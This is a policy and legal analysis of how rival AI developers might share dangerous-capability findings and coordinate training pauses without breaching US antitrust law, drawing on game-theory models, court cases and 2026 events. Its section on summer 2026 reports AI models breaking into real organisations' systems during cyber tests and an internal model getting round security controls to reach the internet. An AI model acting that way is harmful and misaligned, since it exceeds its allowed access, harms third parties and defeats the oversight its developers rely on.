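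Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams with the highest enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give a probability of disaster of zero in the first situation, one third in the second, and five twelfths (about 42%) in the third. A leader that can see a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, whereas a leader with a wide lead can be careful and still stay ahead.

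In the model, the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own if enmity between them is low and capability matters little compared with the willingness to take risks.

The result concerns information about capabilities, not about hazards. All the teams in the model already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety, so they would learn nothing from a warning. B, however, learns from A's finding both that a certain ability is dangerous and that A has reached it. A could explain the hazard and the test but withhold its own model's score, although B would then have less reason to believe the warning. Armstrong and colleagues see a similar drawback in secrecy, which can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

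These teams all start out equal, unlike real rivals. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four scenarios, "Trust", both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will take advantage of them, much as in the middle range of the invented game. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard rushes to catch up. According to the newspaper, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips. That is a reason to brief rivals, especially those that are behind.

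### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a complete scheme for such a response in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
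4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A has already taken the first two steps. Its briefing would complete half of the third, since B and C would know of the discovery but might not pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what would make the other developers pause. The last column of the table below applies the invented game to each version.

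| Version | Why the other developers pause | Evidence for which it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Strong evidence; weaker evidence if the pressure makes continuing costly enough |
| Pausing agreement | They have agreed to pause under certain conditions | Middling evidence; weak evidence only if breaking the agreement carries a penalty |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they have agreed to pause if any model fails | As for an agreement, with the same tests for everyone |
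| Legal requirement | The law makes them run the tests and pause | Even weak evidence, if the authorities enforce the law |

The legal risk also varies between versions. The voluntary version has a practical weakness for A too, because it relies on public pressure, and a confidential briefing through the Forum creates none. B could ignore the finding without anyone outside the group knowing.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's September essay suggests that developers in democratic countries might agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to meet specified safety requirements before its developer took it further. As in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers would set the condition for stopping before anyone had a finding to dispute.

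### What one disclosure led to in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 partly test the argument. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* states that the company began reviewing its own tests in response. The review covered more than 141,000 test records and uncovered the three break-ins, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic then suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

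The claim that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review is well supported. Anthropic gives this explanation, and the review followed within nine days. Straight Arrow News reports that some security experts suggested OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic an opening to talk about its own mistakes, so Anthropic may have deliberately left the April break-ins unreported until then. That seems unlikely, and Xinhua reports that two of the three organisations did not know of the intrusion until Anthropic told them, which fits Anthropic's claim that it had overlooked the break-ins. The review's findings led Anthropic to stop some of its work.

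Anthropic stopped only part of its work. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian news article on Anthropic's statement of 31 August, reports that the company halted external cyber tests and briefly halted internal ones. Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in its riskier environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the external tests and most of this training, but some of the riskier environments were still waiting for a manual check or a better monitoring system. ITPro reports that Anthropic based its tighter controls on OpenAI's evidence as well as its own, so the exchange of information evidently affected how it resumed work. In September Anthropic announced the results of a wider search. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*,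 reports that the search raised the number of tests in which a model had reached the open internet to four, and that the same outside partner had built them all.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its own training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release, while its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped in August, the closest they came to a coordinated pause in the whole period. But OpenAI paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, not because Anthropic had paused. Each company had strong evidence about its own models, which in the invented game is enough for a developer to pause without any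 promise from its rival.

OpenAI's disclosure was public, however, and A is considering a private briefing. Customers, journalists and politicians heard of the attack while the White House was deciding how far to regulate advanced models, and a company that had declined to check its own records would have looked negligent. OpenAI also had less choice than A about whether to speak, because the victim had already announced the break-in. Anthropic's first step in response was easy, since it only had to search records it already held. Running A's pathogen test would also be fairly easy, but stopping the training of a major model would not.

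The summer's events affected the debate about a general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Holland & Knight identifies them as the growing use of AI to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him, though Elon Musk supported only a limited pause. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

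Meta refused to coordinate. On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote that every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mathur reports that he cited Meta's own decision to hold back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. If that account is right, Meta found a delay worthwhile whatever its rivals did, which shows that a developer can reject coordination and still slow down. The account does not support the idea that a rival's warning would make Meta slow down, because Zuckerberg presented the delay as Meta's own decision.

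OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September, once more in response to an incident of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. The evidence from July to September therefore supports a modest version of A's hope, in which a disclosure leads rivals to investigate and they pause if they find something alarming themselves. None of these companies is known to have stopped training solely because of a competitor's warning.

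### Pausing only with a lead

In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic made any pause conditional on having a lead over its competitors, so the incidents cannot have caused that change of policy. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when everyone's capabilities are public, because its level of safety increases with the size of its lead.

If B had such a policy, A's briefing could backfire. On learning that A's model had reached the same dangerous capability, B would realize that its lead was smaller than it had thought and have less reason to pause. Learning that A had stopped training would have the opposite effect, so B would need to hear about the pause as well as the finding.

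The policy did not prevent Anthropic from pausing on its own later in the year. When it postponed its next main training run in November, it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, called the six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. Anthropic may have believed its lead was large enough to allow the delay, or it may have been willing to do more than its policy required.

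Its rivals learned of the delay from a public essay. OpenAI's leaders published their own statement a few hours later, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. UA.News, which compared the two statements on 3 December, mentions no matching delay at OpenAI.

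## Which facts competitors may exchange

Unlike Anthropic, which announced its November delay publicly, A plans to tell only B and C. Its first two messages, about the finding and the pause, contain only facts, but competitors can break Section 1 just by exchanging facts. Whether they do depends largely on what the facts reveal, how recent they are and who else can see them.

### Competitively sensitive information

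Competitively sensitive information is non-public information that would help a rival predict a firm's conduct in the market. Next month's prices, production plans and launch dates are typical examples. The Sherman Act doesn't list such facts, so what counts as sensitive depends on the industry.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, an apartment management company, filed on 6 July, defines competitively sensitive information for rented housing. The definition covers past, present or future information about a building that someone could reasonably use, alone or combined with data on other buildings, to work out supply, demand or rents. It also covers a manager's pricing formula and strategy. It excludes information that anyone can easily obtain, but a fact that a rival shares privately is excluded only if the general public has ready access to it.

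By analogy, developer A's prices, computing capacity, training timetable and release dates are all sensitive, because its rival B could use them to work out what A will sell and when. A flaw in one of A's safety filters is probably not sensitive. An unreleased model's test score falls somewhere in between.

### How an exchange can break the law

In *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), Sotomayor, then a federal appeals judge, explained that a plaintiff can base two different claims on an exchange of information.

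In one type of claim, the plaintiff uses the exchange as evidence of a wider agreement. Suppose developers A, B and C all stop training in the same month, and no document shows that they agreed to. Parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement, but a court may infer one if there is other circumstantial evidence, such as a regular flow of sensitive information between the firms. If the court infers an agreement to fix prices, the per se rule applies.

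The other claim is that the exchange itself was illegal. The plaintiff must show that the firms agreed to exchange information and that this harmed competition, but need not show that they agreed on prices or output. Courts judge this claim under the rule of reason, so A could argue that its briefing did competition more good than harm.

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court accepted that exchanging information can be unlawful even without an agreement to fix prices. Eighteen companies that controlled 90% of the market for cardboard boxes in the south-eastern United States gave one another price information, each expecting the same in return. The government did not claim that they had agreed to keep to any price, but the Court found that the exchange had stabilised prices. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Court also treated the separate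 disclosures together as an agreement to exchange prices. A court could likewise connect briefings that two AI developers gave each other months apart. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already signed an agreement to share information, so a plaintiff would mainly have to argue about the effects of the sharing.

*Container* left it unclear whether such exchanges were illegal per se. The Court ruled in 1975 that they were not. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers exchanging prices, it explained that such exchanges do not always harm competition and can sometimes make a market more efficient. Courts should therefore look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Justice Department (2010) also acknowledged that some exchanges are neutral or even good for competition, because a business that understands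 its market wastes less.

### The factors in *Todd v. Exxon*

*Todd* shows how courts apply this test. The plaintiff sued on behalf of current and former Exxon employees, accusing 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing details of what they paid managers and professionals, and using those details to hold salaries down. Sotomayor considered the following factors.

| Factor | Less suspicious | More suspicious | Allegation in *Todd* |
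|---|---|---|---|
| Market structure | Many firms; products that are hard to compare; customers who can wait | Few firms; similar products; customers who cannot wait | The 14 companies had 80–90% of the market, and workers cannot store their labour to sell it later |
| Age | Past data | Current data and, above all, future plans | Current salaries and future salary budgets |
| Specificity | Industry averages | Details of particular firms or transactions | Figures for groups of as few as three companies; the budgets of individual companies |
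| Public availability | Anyone can see the data | Only the competitors can | Employees could not see the data |
| Meetings | Few or none | Frequent, with assurances about how firms will use the data | At least three a year, with assurances that the companies would use the data to set pay |

The companies' jobs were not directly comparable, since an engineer at one may do quite different work from an engineer at another. According to the complaint, Chevron therefore supplied 155 benchmark jobs, and the other companies matched their own jobs to them. If a job carried more or less responsibility than its benchmark, the companies expressed the difference as an agreed percentage. Exxon could match 70–80% of its jobs this way. Sotomayor considered these efforts "extremely telling", because firms that have made their jobs comparable can coordinate what they pay for them.

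The plaintiff put the effect at $20 million a year, or 2.5% of Exxon's $800 million salary budget. The appeals court revived the suit, which a lower court had dismissed, but did not decide whether the claim was true.

Defendants can also win under these factors. An administrative law judge at the FTC applied them to McWane, a supplier of iron pipe fittings, and found its information exchange lawful after a full hearing, as the law firm Robins Kaplan recounts.

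### Agri Stats and RealPage

The government has recently revived this kind of case against companies that collect data from competitors and pass it on. In 2023 the Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, which took figures on prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back in detailed reports. The processors' customers, such as restaurants and grocers, could not get the reports. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. The judge still let the case proceed, and the trial would have been the first federal one in decades to focus on information exchange.

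The parties settled on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial. *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reported on 11 September that the court had given its final approval. Agri Stats must stop reporting non-public prices and stop breaking down production figures by company or plant. It must also offer most of its information to buyers. The data in its remaining reports must be at least 45 days old on average, and WilmerHale notes that data on production decisions must be at least 90 days old. When the Justice Department announced the deal, the official then leading its Antitrust Division said it was "a significant red flag" if companies considered information too sensitive for the wider market but shared it with their closest competitors.

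RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used landlords' confidential data and so weakened competition between them. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed that the software would not use competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent. It also agreed to stop surveying the market for sensitive information and to keep discussion of non-public data and pricing strategy out of certain user meetings. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*.

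The federal settlement did not end the litigation against RealPage. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the deal. In Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the settlement made their claims moot. Renters had also sued, and *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 16 October 2026) reports final approval of settlements with dozens of landlords worth about $360 million. An AI developer that settled with the Justice Department could likewise still face suits from states and private plaintiffs.

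Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and the agencies have withdrawn the general guidance that businesses relied on. In 2023 they withdrew their policy statements on health care, which had described some exchanges as safe. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Felstead notes that Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allows. In February 2026 the agencies invited comments on new guidelines, and they were still working on them on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia urged them to examine information sharing closely and to refuse exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.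 On 17 November, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors whether existing law could accommodate safety cooperation between AI companies or the agencies needed to clarify it.

### The cybersecurity statement of 2014

The most reassuring official text for AI developers is a joint statement that the Justice Department and the FTC issued on 10 April 2014 about companies that warn each other of cyberattacks. Crowell's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014) quotes the agencies' conclusion that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns".

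According to Benton's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, the agencies reasoned that threat data is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike current or future prices, output and business plans. A bank can use the digital signature of a piece of malicious software to block it, but not to find out what another bank will charge for a mortgage.

The comfort was conditional. Companies needed safeguards to limit the exchange of sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). The agencies also warned against using such sharing "as a cover" for limiting competition, and the National Law Review advised companies to check how a sharing scheme worked in practice as well as on paper. As Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points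 out, the statement gave no safe harbour and no protection from liability. (Congress later passed a separate exemption for some cybersecurity sharing.)

The statement still has some influence. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Antitrust Division, alluded to it in 2026 when he discussed safety cooperation, and said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

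The agencies' reasoning applies very well to some of what developers want to share. Jailbreaks and the traces an attacker leaves are threat data in almost the same sense as in 2014. So is much of a test method, because B can use it without learning anything about A's plans. The reasoning fits a capability finding less well, because the finding describes the sender's own product rather than an attacker, and customers have not yet seen A's product.

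The intended effect is different too. When one bank warns another about malicious software, both hope to carry on business as usual. When developer A shares a dangerous-capability finding with developer B, A hopes that B will change what it builds, and perhaps stop for a while. If B adds a filter, competition suffers very little. If B delays a product, a plaintiff could argue that the information reduced output, a harm that the 2014 statement assumed threat data would not cause.

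### A's finding and A's pause

The structure of the market counts against A whichever fact it shares, because A, B and C belong to a small group of leading developers and courts worry more about exchanges in concentrated markets. Although their models are not interchangeable like cardboard boxes, a shared set of tests could serve the same purpose as Chevron's benchmark jobs. Once every developer runs the same test in the same way, each can place the others' models on a single scale, which makes the safety evidence more useful but also makes the companies' progress easier to compare.

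A's finding is current, specific to one company and confidential, and each of these features looks suspicious under *Todd*. But B could not use a description of how a novice might misuse a model to set a subscription fee, and the test method would help B make a safer product. Most of the legal risk in the first message comes from the score and the identity of the model. If A leaves those out, the message is close to the threat information of 2014.

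A also has a better reason for confidentiality than the meat processors did, because publishing the laboratory details would help attackers. The processors had no safety reason to hide their figures from grocers.

This explanation does not cover the second message, since an attacker gains nothing from knowing that A has paused. A could tell the public at the same time as its rivals, and keeping the news between the three companies would raise the Justice Department's "red flag". A's pause is current information about production, and the resumption date is a plan for future production, which is the most suspicious kind of information under *Todd*.

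Sharing its return date may not even serve A's purpose, because B would learn how long it would have the market to itself if it carried on. If A plans to return in March, B can aim to launch in February. A therefore has a commercial reason to keep the date private and a legal reason not to send it to B and C alone. Publishing the date would reduce the legal problem but not remove it, because plaintiffs can also cite public statements as evidence of an agreement, as they did in the subscribers' lawsuit of September 2026.

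### Eight items compared

No court or agency has ranked facts about AI models by sensitivity. The ratings below are based on the *Todd* factors and the reasoning of 2014, and a court could disagree with any of the ratings.

| Item | Safety value | Competitive sensitivity | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | High: shows rivals that the danger is real | Low for a model on sale; high for an unreleased one | Whether a model passed a threshold, without the score, name or date |
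| Test method | High: rivals can test their own models | Low, unless it contains trade secrets | Written procedure without hazardous details; test questions only for biosecurity staff |
| Jailbreak | High if it works on several companies' models | Low: describes a flaw, not a plan | The technique, after A has fixed its own model |
| Mitigation | High: rivals can copy the protection | Low for the technique; higher for its cost | How the safeguard works and how much it blocks, without costs or launch plans |
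| Model size | Moderate: helps rivals judge which of their models to test | High: indicates costs and progress | A broad category that many existing models already fit |
| Training schedule | Low for testing; moderate as reassurance about a pause | Very high: reveals future output | A public statement that training has stopped |
| Release date | Low, unless users need a warning before the launch | Very high | Nothing until A announces it to customers |
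| Customer list | Almost none | Very high | Technical traces of a malicious account, without other customers' details |

The information most useful for safety is mostly less commercially sensitive. A rival developer most needs the test method, the jailbreak and the mitigation, which are also among the easiest to share lawfully. The exception is the result of a test on an unreleased model, which is useful for safety but commercially sensitive.

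### A result on an unreleased model

Suppose developer A tells its rival B that A's unreleased model scores 71% on a pathogen test and the model A already sells scores 48%. B learns that A has a new model that works well enough to test and is 23 points better on this kind of biology. If B has run the same test, it also learns whether it is ahead or behind. Biology matters to drug companies, so the scores are commercial information even though A collected them for safety.

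B might race to catch up, which would alarm anyone worried about pathogens but would hardly trouble a competition authority, since it makes rivalry more intense. Or B might see that A is no closer to a launch than B is, and relax, which is the reaction that concerns competition law. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether B had slowed down because it no longer feared A or because it feared the pathogen.

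Delaying disclosure, the standard remedy for sensitive data, does not work here. If A applied the 90-day rule from the Agri Stats settlement to its decision to pause training for six weeks, B would learn of the pause almost seven weeks after it ended. A delayed warning about a dangerous ability could arrive after B had released a model with the same ability.

Removing details works better. A can replace the score with a statement that a model crossed a threshold fixed before the test. B will still guess that A has something new, but it will not know how good the model is or when it will go on sale. If A can get the same dangerous help from a model already on the market by using better prompts, it can report that result and leave out the unreleased model. A could also send B only the test and recommend running it soon.

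Without the score, developer B may not know whether developer A's model barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, or whether A set the threshold low. B can still run the test on its own model. A could reasonably start by sharing the threshold result and the method, and disclose a score only if its lawyers agree that the other developers cannot judge the danger without it.

### A briefing before and after editing

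An invented first draft of A's message shows how easily safety and commercial facts mix:

> Our next model, due out on 4 March, scored 71% on our pathogen test. The one we sell now scores 48%. We have stopped training and expect to restart in mid-January. Because of the delay, we may lose two drug companies that were about to sign. We don't think anyone should ship a model at this level yet. Where are you with yours?

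After editing, A might send this:

> In our tests, a model gave novices usable help with a laboratory step that normally takes specialist training. The model crossed the danger threshold we had set before the test. We attach our method, without hazardous details, and your biosecurity staff can ask ours for the test questions. If a model has strong biology skills, we recommend testing it with its safeguards switched off. A filter on requests about this step blocked most of the dangerous answers, and we attach a description. We ask that you decide for yourselves what to do with this information and that you not send us your training or release plans.

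The edited version leaves out both dates, both scores and the two customers. It also leaves out the question about B's progress, which would have invited B to share sensitive information, and the remark that nobody should ship, which a plaintiff could read as a proposal. It gives B a method, a safeguard and a clear recommendation, none of which were in the draft.

The new version also leaves out the news of the pause. A can announce the pause on its website, where customers will see it at the same time as B and C. The last sentence of the new version helps only if the companies act on it. If A's chief executive telephones B's the next day to ask about B's launch, the careful wording will not protect either company.

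### The usual safeguards

Before any exchange, the companies should write down its purpose and the kinds of information it requires. Mondaq recommends a narrow definition of the project, limits on sensitive exchanges and independent decisions by each company. "Helping members test for and block assistance with pathogens" is a usable purpose, but "discussing the pace of development" would invite talk about competitively sensitive topics. A lawyer who knows the limits can check documents in advance and stop a meeting that goes beyond them.

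Good records help show later what the companies did and did not discuss, though they can also help a plaintiff if the conversation was improper. The proposed Willow Bridge judgment indicates what the Justice Department may want to see. If Willow Bridge attends a RealPage meeting that the judgment bars it from, it must report the date, place, participants and content within 30 days and hand over the documents. The company must also train its employees every year and appoint a compliance officer. The judgment's ban on sharing sensitive data covers phone calls, text messages, chats and shared documents as well as formal meetings, so developers should not expect informal channels to be any safer.

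Companies often protect their data by combining it into one figure, which is called aggregation, but this works badly for a small group. Suppose A, B and C publish only their average score of 50%, and B knows that it scored 40%. The three scores must add up to 150, so B can work out that A and C scored 110 between them and are ahead on average, at 55%. Aggregation is not a complete defence even in larger groups. The Sling, a competition-policy publication, describes a government statement stressing that aggregated information can still harm competition.

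Many companies also keep sensitive information away from staff who could misuse it. A's briefing should go to B's biosecurity team, not to the people who set prices and release dates. But only senior executives can halt the training of a major model, and they probably approve its release date too. B's biosecurity team can largely avoid this problem by running A's test on B's own model and reporting the result to the executives, who can then decide whether to halt training without needing A's figures.

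Such procedures reduce the risk of sharing sensitive facts but do not remove it. The oil companies in *Todd* sent their salary data through an outside consultant, who combined it before distributing it, and the court still let the case proceed. According to Robins Kaplan, the FTC's settlement with Star, another company in the pipe-fittings case, raised a similar worry that an exchange could be at risk even with the traditional safeguards in place. A should therefore take the resumption date out of its message to B and C before it decides which lawyer will attend the meeting.

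## When parallel pauses become an agreement

Suppose A edits its briefing as carefully as it can, and B and C stop training a week later. An outsider would see three competitors pausing at almost the same time. Section 1 forbids this only if they agreed to it, so a plaintiff would have to show how the three pauses came about.

### What counts as an agreement

In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an unlawful agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Each company must commit itself to the plan and understand that the others have done so. A company that only predicts what a rival will do, even correctly, has not made that commitment.

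Federal judge Amit Mehta relied on this difference on 30 September 2026, when he dismissed two publishers' antitrust claims over the AI summaries in Google's search results. The publishers expected Google to send them readers in return for free content, but "an expectation is not an agreement", he wrote, according to Reuters' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. The case was not about coordination between rivals, but the distinction matters just as much to A, which may expect B to pause without having any agreement with it.

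Two old cases about cinemas show how courts distinguish an agreement from parallel conduct. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains that dominated the Texas market wrote to eight film distributors. He demanded that they require other cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films and to stop showing those films in double bills. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew its competitors had received the same demand. The distributors then imposed the terms in several Texas cities.

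The Supreme Court inferred an agreement even though there was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. The terms broke sharply with past practice. A distributor that imposed them alone risked losing business, while all stood to gain if everyone did. The companies had also failed to call as witnesses the executives who could have denied an agreement. The Court added that it was enough that the distributors had joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

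In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the major distributors for films on their first release. They all refused and kept first releases for cinemas in the city centre. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. City-centre cinemas drew larger audiences, so each distributor had a good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. The Court held that parallel behaviour can help to prove an agreement but is not enough on its own.

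In the invented game, each developer has its own reason to pause when the evidence of danger is strong, as the distributors in Baltimore did. When the evidence is mixed, B should pause only if it is confident that A will too, and a plaintiff could ask where B got that confidence.

If developer A publicly stops training, its rival B may lawfully observe this, conclude that A is serious, and stop too. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, meaning that the firms adapt to one another without making any promises.

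### How much a plaintiff must prove

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) governs the first of the tests a lawsuit must pass before it reaches a jury, when a judge decides whether the complaint deserves an answer. Telephone and internet subscribers accused the regional companies that had emerged from the old Bell telephone monopoly of agreeing not to enter each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Describing parallel conduct and asserting that the companies conspired is not enough, especially when the conduct has an obvious innocent explanation. In this case, each former monopolist might have preferred to stay in its own territory even without an agreement.

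The *Twombly* plaintiffs had also quoted the head of one of the companies, Qwest, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court pointed out that in the full newspaper article he had also called such business economically unsustainable, which gave Qwest its own reason to stay out. An executive's published remark can therefore support a claim of conspiracy, but a judge may consider it alongside the rest of what the executive said.

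*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) set the test for a later stage, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. American television makers claimed that Japanese companies had conspired for about 20 years to sell at a loss in the United States and drive them out. The Supreme Court thought it implausible that anyone would lose money for so long with so little prospect of recovering it. It held that to reach a trial, plaintiffs need evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the defendants acted independently. This evidence must be stronger when the alleged plot makes less economic sense.

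A conspiracy to pause would make more economic sense than the one alleged in *Matsushita*. Training a major model is expensive, and a developer that knew its rivals had stopped could delay the spending without falling behind. But a developer might also pause solely because it feared causing an epidemic. If the evidence fitted both explanations equally well, *Matsushita* would favour the developers.

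### Plus factors

"Plus factors" are the additional facts that turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement. Courts have no fixed list of them and consider them together. The examples below apply the usual factors to a pause by B.

| Plus factor | Would suggest an agreement | Would suggest B's own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct against self-interest | B gives up a launch although its own tests were reassuring | B's tests show a danger serious enough to stop whatever C does |
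| Motive | B's executives write that a joint pause would save them a costly race | They write that they fear liability for an attack |
| Contact | The chief executives speak privately just before the pause | Biosecurity staff exchange only a test method |
| Break with past practice | All three suddenly adopt the same new condition for resuming | B follows a policy it published a year earlier |
| Checking on each other | B reports to A that it has stopped | B tells the public |

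In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers California limited the weight of some of these factors. Guitar buyers claimed that manufacturers had agreed on minimum advertised prices, pointing in part to the manufacturers' similar policies and attendance at the same trade-association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim, reasoning that competitors usually share a motive to earn more and may attend meetings for ordinary reasons. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could not prove an agreement to pause merely by showing that A and B belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

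The court was more suspicious of extreme action against a company's own interest. If a move is so dangerous to make alone that no reasonable firm would attempt it without assurances, a court may infer that the firm received some. If several developers pause together, a plaintiff could quote their earlier statements about how ruinous it would be to pause alone. The developers could answer that some companies did pause alone in 2026 and survived.

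### Proposals that nobody accepts

If A proposes a joint pause and B refuses, there is no agreement and so no breach of Section 1, which does not punish attempts to reach one. But A could still face action under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The Federal Trade Commission interprets that ban as covering invitations to collude, meaning proposals that would produce an unlawful agreement if a competitor accepted. The agency reasons that such a proposal has little merit even if it fails, and that an accepted one may be hard to detect.

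The proposal can be made in public. Valassis and News America were the only two publishers of the coupon booklets in American newspapers, and they had been fighting a price war. On a 2004 call with financial analysts, the head of Valassis said the company would raise its prices and stop pursuing News America's customers if News America left Valassis's customers alone, and that otherwise the price war would resume. The Commission charged Valassis with inviting its competitor to collude, and the company settled in 2006.

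U-Haul, which rents out removal trucks, approached its rival Budget both privately and publicly. According to the Commission's 2010 complaint, U-Haul's chairman told managers to contact Budget about raising rates. On a 2008 analysts' call that he knew Budget would monitor, he said that U-Haul had raised its rates and would wait a while for Budget to follow. He indicated that Budget's prices could stay 3–5% lower without provoking U-Haul to cut its own. U-Haul settled too, so no appeals court ruled on the theory in either case.

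These statements contained far more detail than investors needed, including what the competitor should do, what the speaker would do in return and what would happen if the competitor refused. A public company must tell investors a good deal about its plans, so the Commission has reason to be careful about treating such announcements as invitations.

Section 5 has a milder remedy than Section 1 because subscribers cannot sue under it for triple damages. A proposal made over the telephone can have worse consequences if the two companies together dominate a market. In 1982 the president of American Airlines suggested to Braniff's president, who recorded the call, that they both raise fares by 20%. The Justice Department sued under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids attempts to monopolise. In 1984 an appeals court allowed the case to proceed even though Braniff had not accepted.

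### A's question and three variants

In its third message, A asks B and C whether they will pause too. A has already told them it has stopped, so they will probably understand what answer it wants. If B replies "yes, for as long as you do", the two companies have exchanged assurances and may have made an agreement. A plaintiff would no longer need plus factors to infer one, because the emails would be direct evidence.

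Pausing without replying isn't safe for B either. A sent the same question to both rivals, just as the cinema manager sent one letter to eight distributors, and B knows that C has received it and that A hopes for a common response. B would do better to refuse in writing to discuss its plans, then run A's test on its own model and record why it decided to continue or stop. Even if B refuses, A still faces some risk under Section 5, although its message is vaguer than those of Valassis and U-Haul. A did not tell B how long to pause or threaten to resume training if B refused.

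A can communicate the same hope in other ways. The first is to publish its finding, without the hazardous details, and pause, asking nothing of its competitors. If B reads the announcement, tests its own model and stops, both companies have acted on public evidence. This gives A much of what it wants from the first two messages at little legal risk. The risk rises if A uses the announcement to suggest terms, such as how long everyone should stop.

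In the second variant, A announces that it will pause if B and C do. On its own, this is an offer that nobody has accepted. If B and C then publicly announce that they will pause too, a plaintiff could argue that they accepted it. An agreement can form even when all the announcements are public.

A case about airline baggage fees tested this kind of statement. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held back because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. When an analyst asked whether AirTran would follow if Delta introduced a fee, he said it would strongly consider doing so. Delta announced a fee within weeks, and AirTran then did the same. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge allowed their claim to proceed. The airlines won in 2017, and an appeals court agreed in 2018 that the evidence did not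 rule out separate decisions. Delta had an independent reason for the fee, since it was merging with an airline that already charged one.

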